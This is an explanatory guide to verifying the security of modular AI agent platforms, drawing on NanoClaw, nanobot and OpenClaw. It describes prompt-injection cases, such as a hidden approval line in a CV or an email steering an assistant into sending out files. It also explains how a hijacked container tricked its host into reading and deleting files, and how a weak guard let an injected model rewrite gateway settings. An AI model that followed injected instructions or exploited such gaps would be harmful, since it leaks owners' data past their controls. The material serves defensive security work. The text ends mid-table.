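# How to verify the security of modular AI agent platforms

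## What an agent platform is and what verifying its security means

An AI agent platform is software that lets a language model act through tools. A language model by itself only produces text. The platform turns some of that text into actions, such as reading a mailbox or running a command, and it also handles the model's messages, memory and permissions. In a modular platform, a separate component does each of these jobs, so developers can replace one without rewriting the rest.

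Verifying the security of such a platform means collecting evidence that certain things cannot happen, such as a stranger giving it orders or a web page making it send out its owner's files. Specialists in formal methods often reserve the word "verification" for mathematical proof, but in its wider sense the word also includes reviewing the design and testing the running system.

### An example platform

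Take a personal assistant that its owner talks to through a messaging app. It has six modules:

- The channel adapter links the platform to one messaging service. An adapter for Telegram, for example, receives Telegram messages and converts them to the platform's own format.
- The gateway authenticates connections and routes messages between the other modules. If an unknown laptop tries to connect, the gateway refuses it.
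- The agent loop assembles the model's input, calls the model and handles what comes back.
- The skill loader reads skills, which are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extend what the agent can do. One skill might explain how to fill in an expense report.
- The memory store keeps notes and past conversations, such as the owner's preferred language.
- The tool runner carries out the model's requests inside a container, which serves as a sandbox: a restricted environment meant to limit what code run by the agent can reach. A command that deletes every file it finds should destroy only the files that the container can see.

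The model usually runs on a provider's servers. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides OpenClaw, an open-source platform with this structure, into seven components, which correspond to these six and the model.

The assistant has eight tools.

| Tool | What it does | Outsiders' text it can bring in | Effect beyond the current run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Returns messages from the owner's mailbox | Anything a correspondent writes | None |
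| List calendar | Returns appointments | Text in invitations | None |
| Fetch page | Returns the text of a web page | The whole page | The request itself reaches an outside server |
| Read file | Returns a file's contents | Files that came from elsewhere | None |
| Write file | Creates or replaces a file | None | The changed file |
| Run command | Runs a shell command in the container | The command's output | Whatever the command changes |
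| Send mail | Sends a message from the owner's address | None | A message the owner cannot take back |
| Save memory | Stores a note | None | The note enters later runs |

Other platforms add tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes the protocol as connecting models to external tools, data sources and services. A weather service could run an MCP server, and any compatible agent could then request a forecast. The example platform starts without any MCP servers.

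### The path of one message

Suppose the owner writes, "Find the plumber's invoice and remember when it is due." The channel adapter receives the message first. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a design in which the adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes it to the gateway's queue.

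The gateway checks who is connecting and whether each message has the right form. In OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a new device needs approval before the gateway issues it a token for later connections, with an optional exception for programs on the same machine. The gateway also compares each incoming message with a schema, a formal description of the fields it may contain and their types. Neither check considers what the words mean, so the gateway accepts a well-formed message from an approved phone whatever the request.

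Next, the agent loop assembles the context window, which is all the text the model is given when it produces its next output. For the plumber request, this includes the platform's standing instructions, the instructions of any loaded skills, notes from the memory store, the recent conversation, descriptions of the eight tools and the owner's new sentence. The model receives all of this as one long sequence.

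The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request that the platform carries out. It consists of a tool's name, here "read mail", and arguments, here the plumber's name as a search term. Producing the call does not open the mailbox, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The model receives a schema for each tool and, later, the result, but never the code that produces the result. The agent loop passes the call to the tool runner, which fetches the email. The loop then calls the model again with the email's text added to the context window.

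The second output is another tool call, "save memory", with a note of the due date. The runner stores the note, and the loop calls the model a third time. The third output contains no tool call, only a sentence for the owner, so the loop stops and the reply goes back through the gateway and the adapter. This cycle is common in agent software. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* describes the same alternation of model output and tool execution in a different framework.

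The agent keeps some data after it replies. Wang and colleagues distinguish working memory, which holds intermediate data during a task, from short-term memory for recent conversations and long-term memory for lasting knowledge such as preferences. The agent has stored the due date in long-term memory, in wording that came from the plumber's email. Next week that wording may appear in the context window of a run that doesn't open any email. A verifier who examines each run separately will miss that it came from the plumber.

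### Why text can act as an instruction

In most software, engineers can separate data from instructions. Database queries written in SQL are the usual example. If code pastes a visitor's input directly into a query, the input may run as a command, which is called SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the input to the database separately, so the database treats it only as data.

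Language models offer no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote each part. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may follow that line as if the recruiter had written it. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. On the example platform, such text could be in the plumber's email, a web page or a calendar invitation.

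Suwansathit and colleagues write that in such a system "the context window is the program". To change how an ordinary application behaves, an attacker has to alter its code or find a bug in it. On an agent platform, adding a sentence to the context window may be enough, and the platform's tools exist largely to add text there.

Developers can make injection harder by training models to rank the user's instructions above anything in the data, or by marking which passages are data. David C regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it, and he thinks the problem may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. His argument rests on how present models work, so a different kind of model might weaken it. For now he recommends treating the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a component that someone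 with fewer privileges can induce to act for them. For example, the plumber isn't allowed to send mail from the owner's address, but could write to the assistant and induce it to send some.

### Why a tool call needs authorisation

If text from outsiders can steer the model, a tool call doesn't prove what the owner wants. It is a request that code outside the model has to allow or reject.

Checking the form of a request is easier than deciding whether to authorise it. In OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the platform compares a call's arguments with the tool's schema before execution. For "send mail", that would catch a missing recipient or a number where an address should be, but not a valid address that belongs to a thief. Authorisation concerns whether this call may run now, for this person and with these arguments. OpenClaw provides a hook for this decision, which runs before each tool call and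 can block it. Whether the hook blocks the right calls depends on the rule that somebody writes into it.

Common interfaces also leave that rule to the platform. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) lets the model discover and invoke tools automatically and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Syed notes that the specification sets no normative security requirements, so a developer can follow the protocol and still build a platform where every call runs without being checked.

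The usual filters on either side of the model don't fill the gap either. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in the protocol's ecosystem, traditional firewalls cannot inspect the intent of a message, and safety filters on the model cannot detect what running a tool will lead to. A useful check must cover both what the call would do and where its arguments came from. Taint tracking can help establish where they came from by following data from an untrusted source to the operations it can influence. If the recipient's address in a "send mail" call came from a web page, the platform could hold the message until the owner confirms it.

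The natural place for this check is a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. On the example platform, one such boundary lies between the agent loop, which handles the model's output, and the tool runner, which can change things. Some tools bypass this boundary. Anthropic, for example, runs certain tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the developer's application receives the response, so a local check would come too late. The example platform runs all eight of its tools itself, so its own code can refuse any call.

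### Review, testing and proof

To verify a platform's security, a verifier needs a security claim, which is a precise statement of what must never happen, against a stated attacker and under stated assumptions. "The assistant is secure" is too vague to confirm or refute. One claim for the example platform might be that it never sends mail to an address outside the owner's approved list, even if an attacker writes every email and web page that the model receives, assuming that the attacker has no access to the owner's phone or computer. A verifier can gather three kinds of evidence for this claim.

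Architectural review examines whether the design makes sense. The reviewer studies the diagrams, the configuration and the code's structure for ways around the rule. For example, "run command" might be able to start a mail program that bypasses the check on outgoing email. Or the approved list might be stored in a file that "write file" can change, so the model could add an address and then send the message, and both calls would look proper. Review can expose such mistakes before anyone has built the platform, but it cannot establish that the finished code follows the design.

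Testing means running the code and looking for flaws in the cases tried. A tester might send the assistant an email that asks for a copy of the owner's files, then check whether a message goes to an unapproved address. One such message disproves the security claim being tested. A refusal is weaker evidence because it covers only that email, model version and configuration, and the same model may respond differently to the same text on another attempt. Testers therefore repeat their attacks and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their stated goal. If 3 of 200 attempts get a message out, the rate is 1.5 percent for those attempts, but a more skilled attacker may succeed more often.

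What a test looks for matters as much as how often it runs, because even a very large suite of feature tests may not include a single attack. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a check on senders' names that passed all its tests. The tests confirmed that matching by name worked as the developers intended, but not that it was safe.

Proof establishes that a property holds in every case of a stated model. "Model" here means a mathematical description of the software and has nothing to do with the language model. Let *permit(a, L)* be the function that decides whether mail may go to address *a* when the approved list is *L*. The property to prove is:

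for every address *a* and every list *L*, if *permit(a, L)* is true, then *a* is in *L*.

No tester could try every address and every list. A proof can cover them all because it follows from the function's definition, and a program called a proof checker can confirm each step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives examples in which Claude, the company's language model, proved security properties of compiled open-source libraries. Some of these proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Running tests could show far less, but these proofs don't cover multithreaded programs or larger inputs.

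A proof covers only what its model includes. The property above would still hold if "run command" could send mail without calling *permit*, or if the mail server interpreted an address differently from the function, but in either case the security claim would be false. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to construct, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the assumptions and the level of abstraction. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, but that does not affect the logic of the argument. Someone still has to review whether the proved property is the one the owner needs, and test whether the running platform matches the description.

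### How people record the flaws they find

When any of this work turns up a flaw, the maintainers or the finder may publish an advisory, a public notice of the vulnerability. For example, an advisory might state that versions of the gateway before 2.4 accept connections without a token, and that version 2.4 fixes this. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a component that harms its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many advisories carry a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and at least four more digits. Malwarebytes' *CVE identifier* gives the example CVE-2014-0160, the flaw known as Heartbleed.

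An advisory may also carry a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. In versions 3 and 4, 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high and 9.0 or above as critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database's scores reflect a flaw's innate characteristics, not its effect on a particular organisation. If a published notice gives no details, the database's staff assume the worst and assign 10.0. The owner of the example platform would therefore have to judge separately whether a critical flaw in the gateway matters on a machine that accepts no outside connections, and whether a medium one in the memory store matters more.

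## Why a clean design is not evidence of security

Serious flaws also occur in platforms whose makers present them as small and easy to read. NanoClaw and nanobot, two open-source assistants that connect a language model to messaging apps, appeared in early 2026 as lightweight alternatives to OpenClaw. Both have a tidy modular structure like the example platform's. Within three months of launch, each had a critical flaw, and a related flaw remained in each after the first fix.

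### NanoClaw and the files outside its container

Gavriel Cohen built NanoClaw because he thought OpenClaw was too large for anyone to review. In *Don't trust AI agents*, Cohen (2026) argues that developers should treat agents as potentially malicious and build the platform to contain the damage. He doesn't think permission checks inside the application are enough, because a determined agent can get around them. NanoClaw therefore runs each agent in its own container, as an unprivileged user with access only to the folders the platform mounts there. "Complexity is where vulnerabilities hide," Cohen writes, and he says a competent developer can review all of NanoClaw in an afternoon.

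Much of this design is sound. Prompt injection can give an attacker control of the agent, so it makes sense to plan for a hostile agent and limit what it can reach. NanoClaw's current security model also keeps real API keys away from the agent. A separate gateway adds them to outgoing requests, so a hijacked agent can use a key but cannot copy it.

An assistant still has to get replies and files out of its container. In NanoClaw, the host program, which runs directly on the owner's machine, writes incoming messages to one database file, and the agent writes outgoing messages to another. The agent puts attachments in a folder called the outbox. The host then reads the outgoing entry, collects the attachments, sends everything and deletes that message's folder.

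CVE-2026-7875 arose because the host trusted what the agent had written. Hinotoi-agent (2026), in *[security] fix(container): prevent host file read/delete via container-controlled outbox paths*, traced the flaw to host code that built file paths from message identifiers and file names supplied by the container. A crafted name or a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) could lead the host to read a file outside the outbox and send it as an attachment. A crafted identifier could also make the host's cleanup delete a folder elsewhere on the machine.

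NVD's *CVE-2026-7875 Detail* (2026) describes the attacker as a compromised or prompt-injected container and lists a critical score of 9.3 from the security company VulnCheck. Hinotoi-agent had scored the vulnerability 8.8 using an older version of CVSS.

Docker, the container software, worked correctly, and the agent never left the container. Instead, the agent got the host to read files for it with all the privileges of the account that runs NanoClaw, which makes the host a confused deputy. Cohen had written of the container that the agent "can't escape it regardless of configuration", and in a narrow sense that remained true. But the assumption that confining the agent's process would also confine the effects of its output was wrong.

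After the fix, the host accepts only plain file names and refuses symbolic links. Before it reads or deletes anything, it checks that the path resolves to a location inside the outbox. NanoClaw merged this change on 30 April 2026, along with similar checks on attachments from messaging services.

The remaining route was file forwarding between NanoClaw agents, in which the host copies a file from one agent's outbox to another's inbox. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-56692* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, the host checked the file's name but followed symbolic links when copying it. A link with a harmless name could therefore expose any file that the host could read. Hinotoi-agent, in *[security] fix(agent-route): reject unsafe forwarded attachments*, proposed refusing such links. OSV gives the flaw a score of 6.8 and lists version 2.1.17 as the first fixed version.

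Before the April fix, forwarding had a name check but ordinary delivery didn't. The fix added a name check and a link check to ordinary delivery, but it didn't add the link check to forwarding. Anyone who compared the two routes line by line could have noticed the difference.

The problem would have been harder to spot in the architecture diagram. The diagram in NanoClaw's security policy has three boxes, with untrusted messages at the top, the trusted host in the middle and the isolated container at the bottom. Every arrow points down, so the diagram omits the route that every reply takes from the container back to the host. An alert reader could have noticed the gap and asked what the host does with the agent's output. The diagram on NanoClaw's home page does include the outgoing database, but it cannot show whether the delivery code follows symbolic links, because that depends on a few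 lines in one function.

The neat pair of databases may even have been reassuring. The documentation describes them as a way to stop a crashed container from corrupting the host's queue, which is protection against accidents. A hostile agent doesn't need to corrupt the queue, because it can write a valid entry containing a dangerous file name.

The same misplaced trust appeared in another part of the platform. The *Nanoclaw* page on vuln.today, which collects the project's CVE records, describes a flaw in how agents ask the host to create new agents (CVE-2026-56693). The host carried out these privileged requests, but the only permission check ran inside the container. A compromised agent could skip the check by writing its request straight into the outgoing database.

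### nanobot's open bridge

nanobot (2026) advertised its core functionality in about 4,000 lines of code, 99 percent fewer than OpenClaw. It reaches WhatsApp through a bridge, a separate component that serves as the channel adapter. That is a reasonable choice, since the rest of the platform then needs to know little about how WhatsApp works.

The bridge accepts connections over WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a connection open so both sides can send messages at any time. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-2577 Detail* (2026), it listened on all the machine's network interfaces and required no authentication. Anyone who could reach it over the network could read the owner's incoming WhatsApp messages, send messages in the owner's name and capture the QR codes used to link a device. A stranger on the same office network might have been able to do this without sending the model anything. INCIBE's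 *CVE-2026-2577* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a CVSS score of 10, the maximum.

The design depended on an unstated assumption that only nanobot's own software would connect to the bridge. According to Tenable's *Nanobot Unauthenticated WhatsApp Session Hijack via WebSocket Bridge* (2026), the security company first tried to contact the developers on 6 February, four days after nanobot's launch. It sent the details on 12 February, and the developers released a fix the next day.

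That fix restricted the bridge to connections from the same machine and added an optional token. According to NVD's record of the follow-up flaw, CVE-2026-35589, the fix was incomplete because the token was off by default and the bridge did not check the Origin header, where a browser names the website that made the connection request.

A web page runs in the owner's browser, so its connections come from the owner's machine. Browsers normally restrict what a page from one site can read from another, but they don't apply this rule to WebSocket connections, so the server has to refuse unwanted ones itself. Any website the owner visited while the bridge was running could therefore connect to it and take over the WhatsApp session. OSV's *CVE-2026-35589* (2026), published two months after the first fix, gives this flaw a score of 8.0 and lists version 0.1.5 as the fix. This time the developers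 had assumed that a connection from the owner's machine must come from the owner's software.

A diagram would show the bridge and the agent as two boxes joined by a line. The line might prompt a reader to ask who else can connect, but they would have to check the code and the default settings to find out. nanobot's published outline of its project structure doesn't list the bridge. The browser would be even easier to miss, because it isn't part of the platform and few people would think to draw it.

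### The case for small code

Simplicity is still a good goal. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic argument for it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under the name economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." They argued that normal use doesn't reveal a mistake that opens an unwanted way in, because normal users don't try to get in that way. Somebody therefore has to inspect the protection mechanism line by line, which works only if the mechanism is small.

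Successful inspection requires economy of mechanism, but a simple design must still be inspected. The same paper lists seven other principles, and a small program can violate any of them. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless someone has granted it, but nanobot's bridge let everyone in unless the owner had set a token. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, but NanoClaw checked for symbolic links on one route out of the outbox and not on another.

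Cohen also argues that small code leaves less to attack. An owner who enables two integrations in a large platform still has the code for all the others, and an attacker may be able to reach some of it. NanoClaw's owners add only the integrations they want. If the example platform's owner uses only Telegram, there is no WhatsApp bridge to attack.

These arguments weaken as the code grows, and NanoClaw has grown. VentureBeat (2026) reported a core of roughly 500 lines in the weeks after the launch on 31 January. Cohen gave a figure of about 3,000 lines at the end of February, and his launch text in Product Hunt's *NanoClaw* gave about 3,900.

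| Source | Stated size | Stated time to review or understand |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Roughly 500 lines of core logic | About eight minutes |
| Cohen | About 3,000 lines | An afternoon |
| Product Hunt | About 3,900 lines in 15 files | About eight minutes |
| Home page of NanoClaw | About 29,300 lines in 200 files | An afternoon |

Some of this growth comes from counting different things. "Core logic" is narrower than the whole codebase, and the home page counts the TypeScript code that runs in production. But the version history of NanoClaw (2026) also shows real growth. The code grew from 39,800 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads) on 24 March to 43,800 on 15 April, and a week later the developers released a complete rewrite. The core used three outside packages in late March, and the home page now lists 12.

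The stated time didn't grow with the code. To read 29,300 lines in a four-hour afternoon, a reviewer would have to read about two lines every second. That pace may be enough to learn how the parts fit together, but not to find a missing link check. If a careful reviewer covers 400 lines an hour, the 3,900-line version would take about 10 hours and the current one about 73, or nine working days. OpenClaw's 434,453 lines would take about 27 working weeks. NanoClaw still has a real advantage, because one person could audit all of its own code. But that audit would leave out some important code, because NanoClaw relies heavily on Anthropic's Agent SDK for jobs such as managing sessions.

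An audit also goes out of date. The rewrite, which the version history dates to 22 April, introduced the two databases involved in CVE-2026-7875, so an audit of the February code could not have found this flaw. Hinotoi-agent had proposed the fix by 25 April.

The published record lists the affected versions as 1.2.0 and earlier, but the fix applies to files from the version 2 design. NanoClaw acknowledges that its version labels were sporadic before 2.0.63, which may explain the mismatch. An owner who relied only on the version number could have wrongly concluded that an early copy of version 2 was safe.

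### What complexity metrics predict

If complex code is more likely to contain vulnerabilities, then measuring complexity should help to find them. Researchers have tested this on large programs by training a statistical model on measurements such as the length of a file or the number of branches in its code, then checking whether the model flags the parts with known vulnerabilities. They judge the model by its recall, which is the share of the vulnerable parts that it flags, and its precision, which is the share of the flagged parts that are vulnerable.

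*Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) studied the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel. The study measured how complex each file was, how often it changed, and how many developers worked on it. Of the 28 metrics used, 24 differed between vulnerable files and the rest in both projects. Models that combined all three kinds of metric found more than 80 percent of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25 percent of the others.

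This sounds better than it is in practice, because vulnerable files are rare. Suppose that 300 files out of 10,000 are vulnerable, with a recall of exactly 80 percent and a false alarm rate of exactly 25 percent. The model would flag 240 vulnerable files and 2,425 others:

precision = 240 / (240 + 2,425) ≈ 9 percent.

About ten out of every eleven warnings would be false, but the model could still save work. Compared with choosing files at random, Shin and colleagues' models cut the number of files to inspect by more than 71 percent but the number of lines by only about 28 percent, which suggests that the flagged files were long.

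Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010) found the opposite balance in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, a study of Windows Vista. Their metrics, which included complexity, had precision of around two-thirds but recall of only about one-fifth, so they missed roughly four in five vulnerable components. A model based on each component's dependencies had lower precision but much better recall. That result fits nanobot's bridge, a small piece of code that was dangerous because of what could connect to it.

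Both studies support using complexity to decide where to look first, but not treating a low score as a sign of safety. The Vista study gives the least support for that because its recall was low. Both studies compare parts within the same large program, so they don't establish that a small program is safer than a large one. They also concern an operating system, a kernel and a browser, written mostly in languages where memory errors are common. The flaws in NanoClaw and nanobot were missing checks, and leaving out a check makes code shorter and simpler.

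### AI-written code that works but isn't secure

Readable code now takes little effort to produce because language models write much of it, and Cohen's design relies on this. When an owner of NanoClaw wants a new feature, a skill supplies instructions and a working example, and a coding agent merges the new code into the owner's copy. The owner can read the addition and try it out, but a working feature is little evidence that the code is secure.

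Several benchmarks run separate functional and security tests on the same AI-written programs. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues gave models 392 tasks that required writing the server side of a web application. They then attacked the programs that passed the functional tests and could exploit about half of them, on average across models.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, one agent produced working code for 61 percent of the requests, but working code that was also secure for only 10.5 percent. About five in six of the working solutions therefore had a security flaw. Giving agents hints about the likely vulnerability didn't solve the problem.

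The choice of tasks partly explains that result. Zhao and colleagues selected requests for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code, so the flaw rate in everyday programming should be lower. The models in both studies are also well behind those of late 2026, which may do better. Testing security separately from function should still be useful. A developer who tested only whether a new WhatsApp skill delivers messages would have passed nanobot's first bridge, because it delivered them correctly.

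### Advisories per thousand lines

A buyer who wants a single number might divide each platform's known vulnerabilities by its size. OpenClaw has 470 advisories. For NanoClaw, vuln.today lists five CVE records, and there are four more in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-17433* (2026), *CVE-2026-17434* (2026), *CVE-2026-18991* (2026) and *CVE-2026-19005* (2026). With the line counts from NanoClaw's home page, the rates are:

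- OpenClaw: 470 / 434.5 ≈ 1.08 per thousand lines
- NanoClaw: 9 / 29.3 ≈ 0.31 per thousand lines

The comparison that makes OpenClaw look three and a half times worse is misleading, partly because it counts advisories for OpenClaw but CVE records for NanoClaw. If the buyer counted only advisories that each project publishes itself, NanoClaw's total would be zero, because its security page lists none.

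The count of nine is also uncertain. CVE-2026-56693 and CVE-2026-19005 both concern the creation of new agents and may describe the same weakness, but NanoClaw's version history includes security fixes that match none of the nine. A fix in March prevented command injection in the code that stops containers, and one in July stopped approved commands from running with more privileges than the agent that requested them.

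The two totals also come from different times, and NanoClaw's size has changed so much that the result depends on which line count is used. Its nine records cover versions from before and after the rewrite. Dividing them by the 3,900 lines in the launch text gives 2.3 records per thousand lines, more than twice OpenClaw's rate.

The largest problem is unequal scrutiny. A vulnerability enters the count only after someone finds and reports it. OpenClaw is far better known, and several research groups have analysed it, including those of Wang and Suwansathit. Fewer people seem to have examined NanoClaw. VulnCheck's *NanoClaw Host/Container Filesystem Boundary Vulnerability via Outbound Attachment Handling* credits Chia Min Jun Lennon with CVE-2026-7875, and VulnCheck's *NanoClaw &lt; 2.1.17* credits the same person with CVE-2026-56692. Without that researcher, the public might not know about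 either of the flaws that exposed host files. According to three of the four INCIBE entries, the project had not yet responded to a report of the problem.

Differences in scrutiny could reverse the ranking by vulnerabilities per line. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have found half of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities but only a tenth of NanoClaw's. OpenClaw would then have 940 in total, or 2.2 per thousand lines, and NanoClaw would have 90, or 3.1 per thousand. NanoClaw's owner would still have far fewer vulnerabilities to worry about because it has less code, but 81 of the 90 would be unknown.

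## Stating the security claims and modelling the threats

NanoClaw and nanobot both relied on false assumptions that a reviewer could have tested if anyone had written them down as claims. A verifier therefore starts by writing down what must never happen, then models the threats by searching the design for ways it could happen anyway.

### Claims that can fail

The verifier turns "the platform is secure" into falsifiable claims by specifying the asset to protect, the attacker, the forbidden outcome and the assumptions for each one. The choice of attacker matters a lot because the people who can reach the example platform control different parts of it.

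- A stranger who sends content controls the wording of an email, a calendar invitation or a web page, but has no account on the platform.
- A skill author controls instructions that the agent loads, and sometimes scripts that run in the container.
- Another user may message the assistant but has no right to everything the owner can reach. One example is a flatmate whom the owner has added so that they can share a shopping list.
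- A compromised model makes whatever tool calls the attacker wants.

The compromised model represents the worst case, so the verifier doesn't have to explain how the attacker took control and doesn't count on the model's training to prevent harm. This makes claims harder to establish, but they still hold if the model is replaced. If no sequence of tool calls can cause the forbidden outcome, then no injected instruction can get the model to cause it. But a stranger's message also passes through ordinary code before it reaches the model. A crafted attachment name could harm the channel adapter even if the model does nothing wrong, so the code that handles outsiders' data needs its own security claims.

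Here is one claim for each attacker.

| Attacker | Asset | What must never happen | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who sends content | The owner's mailbox, calendar and files | The stranger's text causes their contents to reach anyone but the owner | The stranger cannot get into the owner's phone, computer or accounts |
| Skill author | Files on the owner's computer | A skill's script reads or changes a file outside the folders that the container can see | The container software has no flaw that lets code escape |
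| Another user | The owner's mail and conversations | The assistant reveals them to that user | The messaging service identifies senders correctly |
| Compromised model | The platform's settings, including its lists of permitted senders and recipients | A tool call changes them | Nobody has altered the gateway's code |

Each claim can fail in an observable way. To test the claim about strangers, a tester could put a unique phrase in one of the owner's files, send an email that asks for the file, and look for the phrase in everything that leaves the platform. The claim about other users fails if the flatmate asks what the owner's doctor wrote and gets an answer. The gateway would have recognised the flatmate's phone, but as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions its holder may take.

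The assumptions need particular suspicion, because a verifier won't look for failures in something they have assumed. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) handle this well in *Beyond the Mandate*, which analyses a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay for things. They separate three baseline assumptions, such as that nobody can forge a digital signature, from eight requirements whose failure they investigate. The screen where a user approves a payment appears in both lists. The researchers assume only that no language model runs it, and they treat faithful display of the payment as a requirement, so they look for ways the screen might mislead the user.

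On the example platform, "write file" might be able to change the list of approved recipients, so the table lists protection of the settings as a separate claim rather than an assumption.

A claim can also hold while the owner comes to harm. In one attack that Aviv and colleagues built, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The merchant's terms state that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. A checking agent should object, but a recent update has loosened its instructions. The user approves the higher ceiling, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature is valid, so the claim that the agent pays only with valid signatures would still hold.

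### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's maintainers have published which security claims they are prepared to defend. *Security trust model* says that one gateway supports one trust boundary, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can also read the conversations of every other agent on the gateway, including other people's conversations. OpenClaw therefore doesn't claim to protect users of the same gateway from each other. An owner who needs that protection has to run separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

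The same page lists findings that the maintainers normally close without action, including attacks that consist only of prompt injection and don't bypass a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. An undated copy of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* also contains this exclusion, along with the statement that "The model/agent is not a trusted principal."

The maintainers distrust the model and already assume that outsiders can steer it, so they don't treat steering alone as a vulnerability. They count it as one only when the steered model does something that the platform's rules should have prevented.

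GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a tool that lets an agent change the settings of OpenClaw's gateway. A guard blocked changes to settings on a list, but developers maintained the list by hand, and it fell behind as they added new settings. A prompt-injected model could therefore change how the platform ran commands, forwarded credentials or applied the operator's policies, and these changes could survive a restart.

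Only the owner's agent had access to the tool. The maintainers still rated the flaw as high severity, because the guard was the explicit boundary between the operator and the model, which they don't trust. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones. If a developer forgets to update the new list, the guard refuses a harmless change instead of accepting a dangerous one.

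In *Prompt injection*, OpenClaw's maintainers explain why they do not rely on the model. They cite a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, where 0.5 percent succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so agents probably took harmful actions more often than these figures suggest. The maintainers add that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten some of the best defences more than 80 percent of the time. They conclude that a good model is the first and cheapest layer, and that hard limits have to come from tool policy, approvals, sandboxes and lists of permitted senders.

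Requiring every report to show a crossed boundary is also practical, because it lets a small team quickly discard most AI-generated reports from automated scanners. According to the *Security Policy*, OpenClaw receives many of these reports and has no budget for paying researchers.

The rule is reasonable for maintainers, but it leaves a lot of work to anyone who deploys the platform. Suppose that a stranger's email persuades the assistant to send them the owner's tax return, and that the owner has enabled file reading and outgoing mail without restrictions. The agent has bypassed no rule, so OpenClaw has no vulnerability to fix, but the owner's claim about strangers has failed. OpenClaw's 470 advisories should therefore contain few such cases, however often they occur. The deployer has to check several things that the maintainers leave open:

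- **Defaults.** The *Security trust model* describes running commands on the host without approval as an intentional default, and sandboxing is optional. On an undated page about its security programme, OpenClaw instead describes a default that denies unlisted commands and asks the user. A deployer should inspect the settings of the installed version and not rely on either page.
- **Approvals.** The maintainers call approval prompts guardrails for the operator's intent. The prompts don't account for every way in which a program can load further code.
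- **Memory.** The *Security Policy* treats memory files as trusted and excludes reports that depend on an attacker having written to them. An agent can write files in its workspace, however, so a stranger may be able to get text into a trusted file by steering the model.
- **Plugins.** These run inside the gateway's process with the same privileges, so installing one means trusting its author as much as OpenClaw itself.

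The security programme page also states that "Nothing is out of scope." This means that the programme covers every part of the project, but the exclusion still limits which reports count as vulnerabilities. A deployer who read only that page could easily expect more protection than the maintainers offer.

### Drawing the system and asking about each part

Many problems that OpenClaw's users report also come from misplaced trust. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub security issues, attributes them to recurring failures at trust boundaries rather than isolated bugs. The study recommends reproducing these reported concerns to find out which ones an attacker could exploit, but they are a good reason to look for threats by following data across those boundaries.

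The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the platform, which in the example are the owner, correspondents, websites and skill authors. Processes are the parts that do the work, here the channel adapter, gateway, agent loop, skill loader, tool runner and model. The data stores are the memory store, mailbox, calendar, files and settings. Data flows are one-way arrows between the other elements, so a reply needs a second arrow. Following this rule for NanoClaw would have meant drawing the route from the container back to the host.

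The analyst then marks the trust boundaries. One surrounds the container. Another lies between correspondents and the mailbox, because anyone can send the owner an email. A less obvious one lies between the memory store and the context window, because saved notes may contain text written by outsiders.

The next step uses STRIDE, a method from Microsoft whose name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat.

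| Threat | Meaning | Example on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger takes the owner's display name in a chat |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | A web page's text replaces a saved due date |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | The log contains a sent email but not the text that prompted it |
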